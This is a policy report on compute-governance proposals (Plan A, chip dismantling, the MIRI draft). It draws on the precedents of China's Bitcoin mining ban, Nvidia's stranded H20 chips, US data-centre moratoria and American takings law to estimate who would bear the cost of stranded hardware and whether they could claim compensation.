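In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and use manufacturers' customer records to trace existing ones. They would then move the chips into licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side's auditors could monitor the other's activity. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would continue to train and sell models there, up to a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. The forecasters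 estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. At today's stock, the remaining 1.5% would be about 260,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the Grok 4 cluster.

Monitoring would cost owners little. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Even 1% of everything Fitzgerald's four companies expect to spend in 2026 would be about $7 billion. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicts that such rules would make the chip business more annoying to work in than about 95% of American industries, and that any effect on prices would be too small to distinguish from the general price trend.

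Moving the chips could cost far more than monitoring them. If the chips had to be moved, their present buildings would stand empty, including about $255 billion worth that the same four companies are paying for in 2026. The governments could avoid most of this loss by licensing existing sites.

#### Why the authors want more compute

Plan A calls for the supply of compute to grow, whereas a falling cap would shrink it. If models are going to improve, Plan A favours larger training runs over better algorithms, because auditors can monitor a data centre but anyone can copy an algorithm, including a secret project. Spare compute would also let developers choose a safer but less efficient method, such as one that keeps a model's reasoning readable, and make up the difference with more chips.

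*ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes governments limiting how quickly companies add new compute and auctioning permits to pay for a public dividend. An auction would give the public the scarcity rent on new chips. If governments instead handed out permits in proportion to past holdings, the largest companies would keep that rent.

Building more would, however, leave both countries with far more compute if the deal collapsed and they returned to racing. The proposal would therefore have the United States put its new capacity in Mongolia, on China's border, and China put its own in Canada. The United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia for long, but its operators could destroy the chips before China seized them. China would be in the same position in Canada. The proposal avoids sites far from the rival because each country might try to keep its chips there,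 and the two might fight over them. Another option is to give each country a kill switch for the other's new chips.

A company would need a high return to invest on these terms. One of the plan's authors estimates a 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk were constant. If every failure destroyed the site, a company could expect to lose about 18% of its spending on servers with a six-year life and just over half of its spending on a building with a 25-year life. These figures are upper limits, since some failures would be partial and a building might survive the loss of its chips. Even so, investors would probably demand a government guarantee, which would pass the risk to taxpayers.

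The host countries would also have demands. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. It also lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the governments that would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Canada and Mongolia would have an especially strong case for payment because they would host sites that foreign governments planned to destroy in a crisis.

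### The reserve as a form of grandfathering

Under Plan A, each side would also keep a smaller stock of chips in storage to fall back on if the deal collapsed. The sizes of the two reserves would reflect the balance of power just before the deal, so the plan would grandfather each side's relative position.

Suppose the balance is measured in compute and the United States starts with 75 units and China with 15, as in the earlier example. A combined reserve of 12 units would give the United States ten and China two. Nothing either country built during the deal would change those numbers. Even if China had caught up by 2035, a collapse of the deal would restore the American advantage of five to one. The reserve would therefore protect the leading state from being overtaken and give both states less reason to compete over construction while the deal lasted.

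It would also encourage them to build as much as possible beforehand, since only chips installed before the baseline date would count. They would argue about which chips to include. The ratio would be five to one if negotiators counted the smuggled third of China's compute, and seven and a half to one if they left it out, so China would have a good reason to declare chips that their owners would otherwise prefer to hide. China might also argue that a balance of power includes more than chips, and ask for credit for its electricity supply or its army.

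#### Compensation for lost secrets

Under Plan A, companies would lose trade secrets more than hardware. In its preferred version, developers would publish all their training code and algorithms, keeping secret only their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some of their data. Any company that could afford the chips could then build a competitive model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their hardware, would lose much of what sets them apart, while cloud companies would gain customers.

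One proposal concedes that developers might have a legal case for compensation and might therefore oppose the plan. It argues that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks and that companies would probably lose less than they would under nationalisation. Governments could also grant temporary patents on the published methods so that developers could charge for their use. The proposal also predicts large public subsidies for safety research, because a company would have little reason to pay for results that its rivals could use for free.

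### Dismantling the chips and the factories

Some people close to Plan A would prefer much tighter limits on compute. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the plan favoured heavy limits on the supply of compute and thought these might gain 15 to 30 years on their own. A Plan A author replied to another critic that a complete shutdown was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

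Supporters of dismantling want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to remove advanced AI chips and the industry that makes them. They argue that this industry would be very hard to rebuild. To print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, using optics from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC also depends on knowledge that no single employee has, which would explain why China has not been able to copy the company through industrial espionage. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind, and China's best manufacturer, SMIC, is further back. If the factories closed and their teams dispersed, a state that broke the agreement would have to train a new workforce and recreate a long chain of suppliers, which would give other states years to notice.

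Closing the factories would matter more than destroying the chips. At Emberson's estimated growth rate, about 70% of today's capacity is less than a year old. If governments destroyed every chip but left the factories open, production at the past year's rate would replace the entire stock in about 17 months. This is also a weakness in Plan A. Destroying the data centres in Mongolia and Canada would delay a renewed race by perhaps a year or two unless the factories also stopped, and by then the factories would probably be larger.

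#### The price of dismantling

Supporters of dismantling expect governments to pay. Governments could buy out the companies and offer to buy chips missing from official records, perhaps at well above the market price. A high price would bring in more hidden chips, but it would also encourage people to acquire chips to sell to the government.

The cost of the factories would come on top of the nearly $700 billion that a complete shutdown would strand at the four companies. It is also unclear how a government could close only the AI part of the industry, because Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips. Inspectors would have to watch any factories that stayed open for phones indefinitely. Closing them would spread the cost to every industry that uses advanced chips, though supporters argue that consumers would lose little because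 phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.

A gentler version would end production of lithography machines, shut down the existing ones and let existing chips wear out. Chip owners would have time to recover most of their costs. ASML, TSMC and their suppliers would bear the loss instead, and the world's stock of chips would take years to shrink.

Hidden chips are the most serious problem for any version of dismantling. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.6% of today's stock, and a smaller share under Plan A, where legal projects would keep growing. If governments had destroyed nearly everything else, the same cluster might be the most powerful in the world. One Plan A author thinks dismantling could be as good as Plan A, but worries that a secret project of this size might spend ten years improving its algorithms while the rest of the world argued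 about how to restart. Supporters of dismantling agree that it becomes less effective each year it is delayed, as chips spread to more places and freely available models improve.

### Money, breakout time and the largest owner

The table uses the earlier estimates of the four companies' 2026 purchases. The estimates omit older equipment, other owners and forgone profit, so they are more useful for comparing the proposals than for predicting a total.

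| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Dismantling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money stranded | $87 billion if a fifth of computing is forbidden, before any reuse; $79 billion for each year of a full shutdown | Little if existing sites get licences; up to about $255 billion if they don't | Nearly $700 billion, plus the factories |
| Time needed to break out | About two months for a run the size of Grok 4's | None for the reserve; about 17 months to rebuild today's stock | A decade or more, unless a state has hidden chips |
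| What the largest owner gives up | Further large training runs, and its chips if it leaves | Its companies' secret methods and secure control of new capacity | All its chips and its allies' chip industry |

In general, states get a longer warning of a breakout only if owners write off more hardware. Plan A partly avoids this trade-off by sparing existing chips and putting future ones at risk. It therefore costs little at the start, but the amount at risk grows with every data centre the two countries build.

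The proposals also differ in what happens to the United States' lead over China. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would keep its fivefold advantage in running permitted models, but it could not train better ones. Plan A would have both countries advance together, which Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* as an enforced tie that favours China because China is currently behind. Under dismantling, the United States would lose five times as much compute as China. It would also lose the influence it has through its allies' control of the most advanced factories, and SMIC would no longer be years behind a working competitor.

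Of the three, only Plan A promises to preserve part of the American advantage even if the deal fails. The value of that promise would depend heavily on which chips the baseline counted. If it counted only working chips, the reserve would exclude capacity that American companies have ordered but not yet received. The United States would therefore probably insist on including data centres under construction, and China would have strong reasons to refuse.

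## Computing hardware stranded without payment: China's mining ban and Nvidia's H20 chips

The costs of all three proposals are hypothetical, but two governments have already made large stocks of computing hardware useless for its intended purpose and paid the owners nothing. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, an industry it had long dominated. In 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed mainly for that market. Many miners limited their losses by moving their machines abroad, but Nvidia found few other buyers for the H20.

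### China orders its miners to stop

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank controls. Computers around the world maintain its records by competing to solve a puzzle through trial and error, and the owner of the winning computer receives new bitcoin. This is called mining, and serious miners use machines that can do nothing else. Analysts measure mining capacity by hashrate, the number of guesses that machines make each second. The usual unit is the exahash per second (EH/s), which is 10¹⁸ guesses a second.

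Cheap power from coal and hydroelectric plants drew the biggest miners to China. Fortune (2021), citing Cambridge University researchers, put the country's share of world hashrate at as much as 75% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. China's share was therefore falling before the ban. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* connects this decline with the growing role of institutional investors in North America.

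In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown to control financial risk. Provinces including Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan closed mines over the following weeks, and China's recorded share of global mining was zero in July and August. Forkast reports that a blanket ban on mining followed in September. The central bank also outlawed all transactions in digital currencies, citing fraud, financial crime and the risk of instability.

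### Where the machines went

World hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It recovered to 194 EH/s by 21 December, almost its level before the ban, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022. The table shows where the capacity was. The Kazakh figure for August and the Chinese figure for January are calculated from each country's share.

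| | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 EH/s (35%) | 71 EH/s (38%) |
| China | 0 | 40 EH/s (21%) |
| Kazakhstan | 22 EH/s (18%) | 25 EH/s (13%) |
| Canada | 12 EH/s (10%) | 12 EH/s (6%) |
| Russia | 14 EH/s (11%) | 9 EH/s (5%) |

Mining capacity in the United States had already risen by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, so not all of the American growth came from Chinese machines. But miners could hardly have restored the world total within six months without moving a lot of existing equipment.

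Foreign buyers had good reason to want the Chinese miners' machines. Bitcoin pays out new coins at a roughly constant rate, however many machines compete for them, so if half of the world's capacity disappears, each remaining machine eventually earns about twice as much. China's ban therefore made the machines more profitable to run abroad. This would have supported resale prices, although owners who all had to sell within a few weeks probably accepted a discount.

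Miners had more trouble finding electricity than finding buyers. Many of those leaving China went to neighbouring Kazakhstan, where mining capacity peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners there to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and began to pursue unregistered miners. Russia had plenty of energy, but its central bank was lobbying to outlaw mining, which may explain why capacity there fell. Miners who moved had to rebuild their sites and accept new political risks.

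### The covert return

China's recorded hashrate jumped from zero to 30 EH/s in September 2021, the month of the blanket ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suspects that many miners had never stopped, because nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Centre estimates location from the internet addresses of miners in large mining groups, but a miner can disguise an address by connecting through a server in another country. In January 2022 its data placed 5% of world mining in Germany and Ireland, where its researchers knew of no significant mines. Chinese miners probably used foreign servers at first and switched to local ones when they felt safer, because a distant connection slightly reduces their earnings.

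The secret mines were small, scattered and often off the public electricity grid. Bitcoin News reports that four years after the ban, the mining company Luxor estimated China's capacity at 145 EH/s, or 14% of the world total. Only the United States and Russia had more. China's capacity had more than tripled since early 2022, though part of the increase must have come from faster machines.

China's mining ban did the most harm to people who could not move or hide their operations, including the owners of mining halls and of the power stations that supplied them. They had little chance of persuading the government to reverse it. Evasion weakened the ban in practice, though the law did not change. The ban had little effect worldwide because the industry grew elsewhere.

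### What portability is worth to an owner

An owner who cannot legally use a machine will choose the best of the remaining options:

Loss = value before the ban − the highest of (sale abroad − cost of moving), (secret use − expected penalty) and scrap value

Suppose a machine is worth $10,000 before a ban, a foreign buyer offers $7,000 for it, and moving it costs $500. An owner who sells keeps $6,500, a loss of $3,500. Running the machine in secret would be worth $8,000, but a one-in-four chance of confiscation reduces that to $6,000 on average, so the owner does better to sell.

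If other countries adopt the same ban and the foreign price falls to $2,000, selling the machine abroad brings in only $1,500 after moving costs. The owner then loses less by hiding it, $4,000 on average. The wider ban adds only $500 to the owner's loss, but it leads the owner to hide the machine instead of exporting it. Governments that close the foreign market therefore need better inspectors or a buyback price above $6,000.

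AI chips are valuable for their size, so moving them costs little relative to their price. But moving them would protect only part of an investment, because data centres have to stay where they are, and Alphabet puts about a third of its spending on technical infrastructure into them. Relocated chips also need power and cooling, and the Kazakh experience suggests that a large fleet could overwhelm its new hosts.

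A state that capped compute on its own would have to choose between protecting its companies and making the cap work. If the United States let companies export their surplus chips, the companies would recover much of their money, but the same computing capacity would operate under another government. If it also banned exports, it would keep the chips away from rivals but increase its companies' losses.

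### The H20, designed for one market

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker models that met the limits, which the government then tightened. Nvidia sold the H800, a modified H100, for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The H20 was a later attempt to stay within the rules.

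The rules focused on how fast a chip calculates, which matters most for training. For inference, a chip often spends more time fetching the model's numbers from memory than calculating with them. Nvidia therefore gave the H20 fast memory and much less calculating power. Mobile World Live reports an estimate that the H20 had 14% of the computing throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip, but the Institute for Progress found it 20% faster than an H100 at inference.

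By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. The Institute for Progress urged the American government to stop the shipments. It argued that developers now used inference to build advanced models, for example by generating training data. American law also barred such chips from Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. To stay under that limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, which the institute thought unlikely.

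On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Five days later it said that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia first expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, and later reduced the figure because it could reuse some materials. Nvidia (2025) reported these results:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| H20 sales in the quarter before the licence rule | $4.6 billion |
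| Charge for excess stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion |
| Further H20 sales blocked in that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter | $8.0 billion |

The $4.5 billion is close to a sunk cost. The $10.5 billion in blocked sales would have covered the cost of the chips as well as a profit, so adding the two figures would count some of the loss twice.

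The speed of the decision increased the sunk cost, because Nvidia had already built chips and ordered parts for customers it could no longer supply. A warning would have let Nvidia cut production, but would also have let customers stock up. When plans to restrict a type of advanced memory leaked almost six months early, the Chinese company Huawei bought a year's supply, according to the Institute for Progress. Governments that announced a compute cap in advance would face the same problem.

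#### How much Nvidia recovered

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company could neither sell nor repurpose the stock (Fortune, 2025). But in the next quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s outside China and, as a result, reversed $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025). That was only 4% of the original write-off, even though AI chips were scarce at the time. Buyers outside China could legally choose faster chips, so one designed around the restrictions on sales to China had little appeal.

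Nvidia could redirect its future production much more easily than its finished chips. The Institute for Progress had predicted that American and allied buyers would take up any factory capacity freed by the loss of Chinese orders. Nvidia's results are consistent with this prediction. Its revenue rose 65% to $215.9 billion in the financial year to January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), so the H20 charge equalled about 2% of a year's sales. The company might have grown faster with access to China, a market that Huang valued at about $50 billion a year, but it was also short of manufacturing capacity.

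### A reversal that neither government completed

The American government reversed its policy within months. It began issuing licences for approved Chinese buyers in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and in August the Trump administration said it would take 15% of the revenue. This was the opposite of compensation, since Nvidia would have to pay the government for permission to make sales that it could legally make without payment in March.

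By then the Chinese government had its own objections. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In a November 2025 call summarised by VectorShift, Nvidia's executives said that large orders never came because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Licensed sales totalled only about $60 million. A 15% share would have given the American government $9 million and left Nvidia with an amount equal to about 1% of its original charge.

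Both governments then did much the same with the H200, a far more powerful chip. President Trump agreed to allow sales after a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, and officials began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. To reach China legally, the chips had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

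About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November 2026, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile had nearly as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, and other chips had arrived through intermediaries. Sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. The chips were as capable as before, but their owners could not get that price without permission to import them.

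Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. The lost business was again small for Nvidia, which reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter.

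### Who bore the H20 loss, and who could resist

Nvidia's shareholders bore most of the $4.5 billion charge, but taxpayers bore some of it. Judging by the company's accounts, the charge reduced its tax expense by about $800 million. A profitable company can therefore pass part of its loss on a stranded investment to taxpayers, even when the government pays no compensation. A new cloud company with no profits may have no tax to save.

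Nvidia's senior managers had some protection. The targets in the company's bonus plan fell automatically after the new export rules, with the highest revenue goal dropping from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to TheEnergyMag. But Chinese customers had to wait for chips or pay more for them.

Nvidia had far more influence than the Chinese miners. Huang lobbied for months before the decision to allow H200 sales, and trade negotiations between Washington and Beijing also helped. But either government could block the sales, so permission from one was worth little without the other's, and Nvidia had much less influence in Beijing. Nvidia also had little hope of winning compensation in court, because an export restriction leaves a company in possession of its goods.

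The American rule also let buyers keep running chips they had already installed. China had about a million H20s when the licence requirement began. The rule mainly affected Nvidia's inventory and future sales, so it is weak evidence of how the owner of a working data centre would respond to an order to switch it off.

### When hardware has nowhere legal to go

American rules have since reduced the number of legal destinations for chips. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries instead of importing them, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned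 buyers.

The rule grandfathers existing arrangements only briefly, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and some shipments already on their way have 30 days of conditional relief. The restrictions also cover later changes in use, so an owner who bought chips legally for another purpose may still need permission to rent them to Chinese customers.

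A worldwide cap would go further and leave few foreign buyers. Under a stock cap, an owner could sell surplus chips only to someone with room under the limit. In the earlier three-state example with an equal ceiling, the largest state has 60 surplus units and the smallest has room for five. At most one-twelfth of the surplus could be sold legally, and the buyer could demand a very low price.

A training-run cap would be less severe than China's mining ban, because training chips, unlike mining machines, can switch to other work in the same building. But the H20 suggests that some chips might not keep their value this way. It was good at inference, yet Nvidia resold little of its H20 stock outside China. Owners of ordinary training chips would be better placed than Nvidia was, because a cap would also apply to their competitors and buyers could not simply choose a less restricted country.

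If regulators set a falling cap on the speed of clusters, manufacturers would design chips to perform as well as possible within the current limit. The next reduction could strand those designs, just as successive American rules stranded the H800 and then the H20.

Hidden hardware would also threaten a worldwide cap. Plan A forecasts that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, but China still had a fifth of the world's mining capacity months after banning mining. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger for large training runs. Mining machines work independently, so owners can scatter them among many small sites, while chips that train a large model need fast connections to one another. Small training runs are easier to scatter, however, and would matter more as a cap fell.

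## American data-centre moratoria and the law of compensation

In 2026 several American politicians tried to stop companies from building data centres. Their measures respond mainly to electricity prices, water use and jobs, and none caps compute. They are still relevant because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and each measure treats existing and half-built sites differently. None would compensate owners. If a later measure shut down existing capacity, its owners would rely on the Constitution, which protects them much better against seizure than against limits on use.

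### Which sites the moratoria spare

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The legislature had passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act in June, but Hochul issued the order instead of acting on the bill. After the November election, the campaign group NY Renews was still asking her to sign the bill.

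The order pauses every application for a discretionary state permit to build or expand a large site, unless officials had judged the application complete before 14 July, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that projects already permitted are exempt and that towns can still issue local permits. Work on a half-built site can therefore continue unless the site still needs a new state permit. The order does not mention renewals for sites under construction, and Kosek and Lee advise owners to check with state officials before relying on this omission (*New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, 2026).

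Lawyers also disagree about how long the pause can last. Hochul's office says it will last up to a year, but it ends only when the state completes an environmental study. Kosek and Lee say the study is due within 12 months, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) finds no deadline in the order.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go much further. It would ban all building and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way, until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains and the effects on local communities, and had expressly ended the ban. The bill has not become law. The table compares it with the New York measures, including S.9144, an earlier state bill described in DLA Piper's *New York Proposes Moratorium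 On Data Center Permits*.

| | Sites already running | Sites with permits but not started | Half-built sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 62 (50 MW or more) | Keep running, but expansion may have to wait | Exempt | Continue unless they need a new state permit |
| Responsible Data Center Development Act (20 MW or more, one year) | Keep running | Keep and renew permits, but cannot get new state ones | Exempt |
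| S.9144 (20 MW or more, at least three years) | Keep running | Keep permits, but cannot get new state or local ones | Continue only if they need no further permits |
| S. 4214 (AI sites, no fixed end) | Keep running, but cannot upgrade | Cannot start | Must stop |

New York could be generous to existing owners because it has so few (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). The order mostly affects planned data centres. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of them to the state's grid, enough to power about 12 million chips at 1,000 watts each, not counting cooling. They would probably never have built many of these projects.

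A dispute over a single unbuilt project can prevent a moratorium from becoming law. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium before New York did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

S. 4214 would be hardest on companies that had bought chips for unfinished buildings. They could not complete the buildings, and adding the chips to an existing site would probably count as a prohibited upgrade. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, which today would rule out most foreign buyers, whereas Chinese cryptocurrency miners were able to ship their machines abroad.

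Working sites would lose value more slowly. The bill does not define "upgrading", so an owner might be allowed to replace a broken chip with an identical one but not with a better one. If officials treated every replacement as an upgrade, the American fleet would shrink as its chips wore out, and the construction ban would gradually become a falling cap on the stock of chips.

#### Bills aimed at models

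Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The act would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar has said it would not pause all AI. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, concerns AI systems and does not mention chips, data centres or payments to owners.

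The bill could still leave data centres idle. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one listed "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that leading models already have such traits by the sponsors' own account. If courts agreed, cloud companies would keep their chips but could not run their customers' best models on them.

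The Limits to AI Act comes from CASSE, a group that campaigns for an economy that does not grow. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents it as a response both to data centres' energy use, water use and pollution and to the danger of losing control of AI. If such a law limited all data centres' energy use, it would affect existing capacity as well as new construction.

### What an exemption is worth

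A ban on new data centres protects the owners of existing ones from competition. The newsletter Law4Startups predicts that a moratorium would make existing capacity scarce, expensive and controlled by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it gives no price data. Rents for H100s have risen, but strong demand can explain that, and a pause in a state with hardly any data centres is unlikely to have had much effect.

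A simple example shows how large the effect of a national ban could be. Suppose customers spend $2 billion a month on computing from ten identical data centres. Each centre earns $200 million a month, roughly what Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a 100-megawatt site. Two more centres are about to open. If total spending stays the same, the twelve centres will earn about $167 million each.

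A one-year ban on the two new centres would keep the income of each of the other ten at $200 million a month. Over the year, each would earn $400 million more than if the new centres had opened, a total of $4 billion for the ten. The two delayed centres would lose up to about $550 million each, on the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Customers would spend the same amount but get one-sixth less computing than twelve centres would have provided.

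A company that owned half the existing centres and both new ones would gain $2 billion and lose about $1.1 billion, while a newcomer with one unfinished centre would lose $550 million. An exemption for existing sites can therefore divide the industry, because the largest owners have much less reason to fight the ban than their smaller rivals.

How much existing data-centre owners gain from a moratorium depends on whether customers can rent computing elsewhere. New York's pause does little for owners there because customers can rent chips in another state. Under S. 4214, the gain would be large at first because computing capacity has been growing quickly, but owners who could not upgrade would slowly lose it as their chips aged.

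This protection would not last under a falling cap. Owners who kept some capacity might still earn a scarcity rent, as chemical companies did under the falling quotas of the Montreal Protocol, but owners ordered to shut down completely would need another source of compensation.

### Seizing property and limiting its use

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Judges apply this rule strictly when the government takes property for itself or gives it to someone else, but far more leniently when the government only limits what owners may do with their property.

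Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, and a few years later the state banned the manufacture of beer. The brewery had been worth $10,000, but was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed Mugler nothing, because it had banned a use that it considered harmful to the public, and Mugler still owned the building and could use it for anything lawful.

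The Court later accepted that a limit on use can go so far that it amounts to a taking. *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) set out the test that judges still apply in most such cases. The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Court considered three factors:

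- how much money the owner lost
- how far the rule upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably based its investment
- the character of the government's action, for example whether it resembled a physical invasion or a general rule for the public good

Penn Central lost because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby plots. The Court also refused to treat the space above the station as separate property that the city had taken entirely. How judges define the property often decides the case, because a rule that destroys all the value of one part may destroy only a tenth of the whole's value.

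A stricter rule applies to land that loses all its value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots in South Carolina, and the state then banned building homes on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a state must pay if it removes every economically beneficial use of land, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. But the Court warned that owners of movable property, particularly goods for sale, should expect that new rules might make it worthless.

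*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) strengthened the rights of owners of movable property by holding that the government must pay when it takes such property, just as it must when it takes land. To support raisin prices, federal rules required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them. The Court ruled for the family but acknowledged that a limit on production, which might have cost the growers just as much, would not have been the same kind of taking.

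### Three orders to the owner of a data centre

#### A cap on training runs

Owners would almost certainly lose a claim against a training-run cap. Like Mugler, they would keep their property and could put it to other uses. Their property might also lose a much smaller share of its value than the three-quarters that Mugler's brewery lost. In the earlier three-state example, the largest state lost the equivalent of only a tenth of its capacity under such a cap.

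An owner's best response would be to define the property narrowly, for example by arguing that the cap had destroyed the value of a network built to let 100,000 chips train one model. But judges would probably consider the whole data centre, as they did with Grand Central.

#### An order to switch chips off

A shutdown would be a much closer case. The government could rely on *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). During the Second World War, federal officials closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more essential mining. The Court held that the government owed nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. The same reasoning could apply to an order to leave chips idle.

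Government lawyers could also argue that owners should have foreseen the rule. S. 4214 quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, would therefore struggle to call a worldwide pause unforeseeable. Owners could reply that the government had encouraged them to build. In September 2026 President Trump was still describing AI as a race that the United States had to win.

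The owners' strongest argument would be that chips lose value much faster than land. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, reasoning that land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. A three-year shutdown would use up half of a server's expected life, so its chips would not fully regain their value. The government could answer that idle chips lose less value when nobody is selling better ones.

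The Tahoe decision also suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of moratoria lasting more than a year. New York's pause has no fixed end date and S. 4214 could last indefinitely, so owners of half-built sites may have a stronger claim than the short official timetable suggests. New York's courts generally protect a builder who has a valid permit and has already done substantial work and spent substantial money, so owners there might also have vested rights under state law, a question Davis Wright Tremaine raises.

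A data centre owner would probably still lose a compensation claim over a short shutdown intended to prevent a catastrophe. The owner's odds would improve if the shutdown lasted for most of the chips' useful life, especially if the company owned little else. Even then, the *Lucas* rule might not help, because it concerns land and the building might still have value as a warehouse. American courts leave owners to bear losses that courts elsewhere sometimes share out. Germany's constitutional court, for example, required payment for some of the losses from the country's nuclear closures.

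#### An order to surrender chips

If officials collected the chips, *Horne* would give owners a strong claim to the chips' full market value. That value usually excludes an owner's expected profits, unless the market price already reflects them. A very good reason for taking the chips would not weaken the claim, because the Constitution requires payment even when a taking serves the public.

Compensation could depend as much on the order of events as on the legal principle. Suppose a cap on training runs cuts a cluster's value from $100 million to $40 million, and the government demands the chips a year later. The government would offer $40 million. The owner would ask for $100 million, because courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the same project for which the government takes the property. The award would depend on whether the judge saw the cap and the surrender as one project.

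The government might avoid paying by banning possession instead. Maryland did this with devices that make rifles fire faster, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* that the state owed owners nothing. Owners could no longer keep the devices in Maryland, but the state had not taken them for itself or anyone else. Chip owners would argue that a nationwide order to destroy their property amounts to confiscation. The Supreme Court has not settled the point, so a government that wanted certainty would do better to offer payment.

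#### Inspectors and trade secrets

Even a plan that left chips running could lead to smaller claims for compensation. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making landlords accept permanent cable television equipment on their buildings. Data-centre owners might make the same argument about cameras and sensors that inspectors install. But the state had set the usual payment to landlords at one dollar, and governments can generally make reasonable inspections a condition of a licence.

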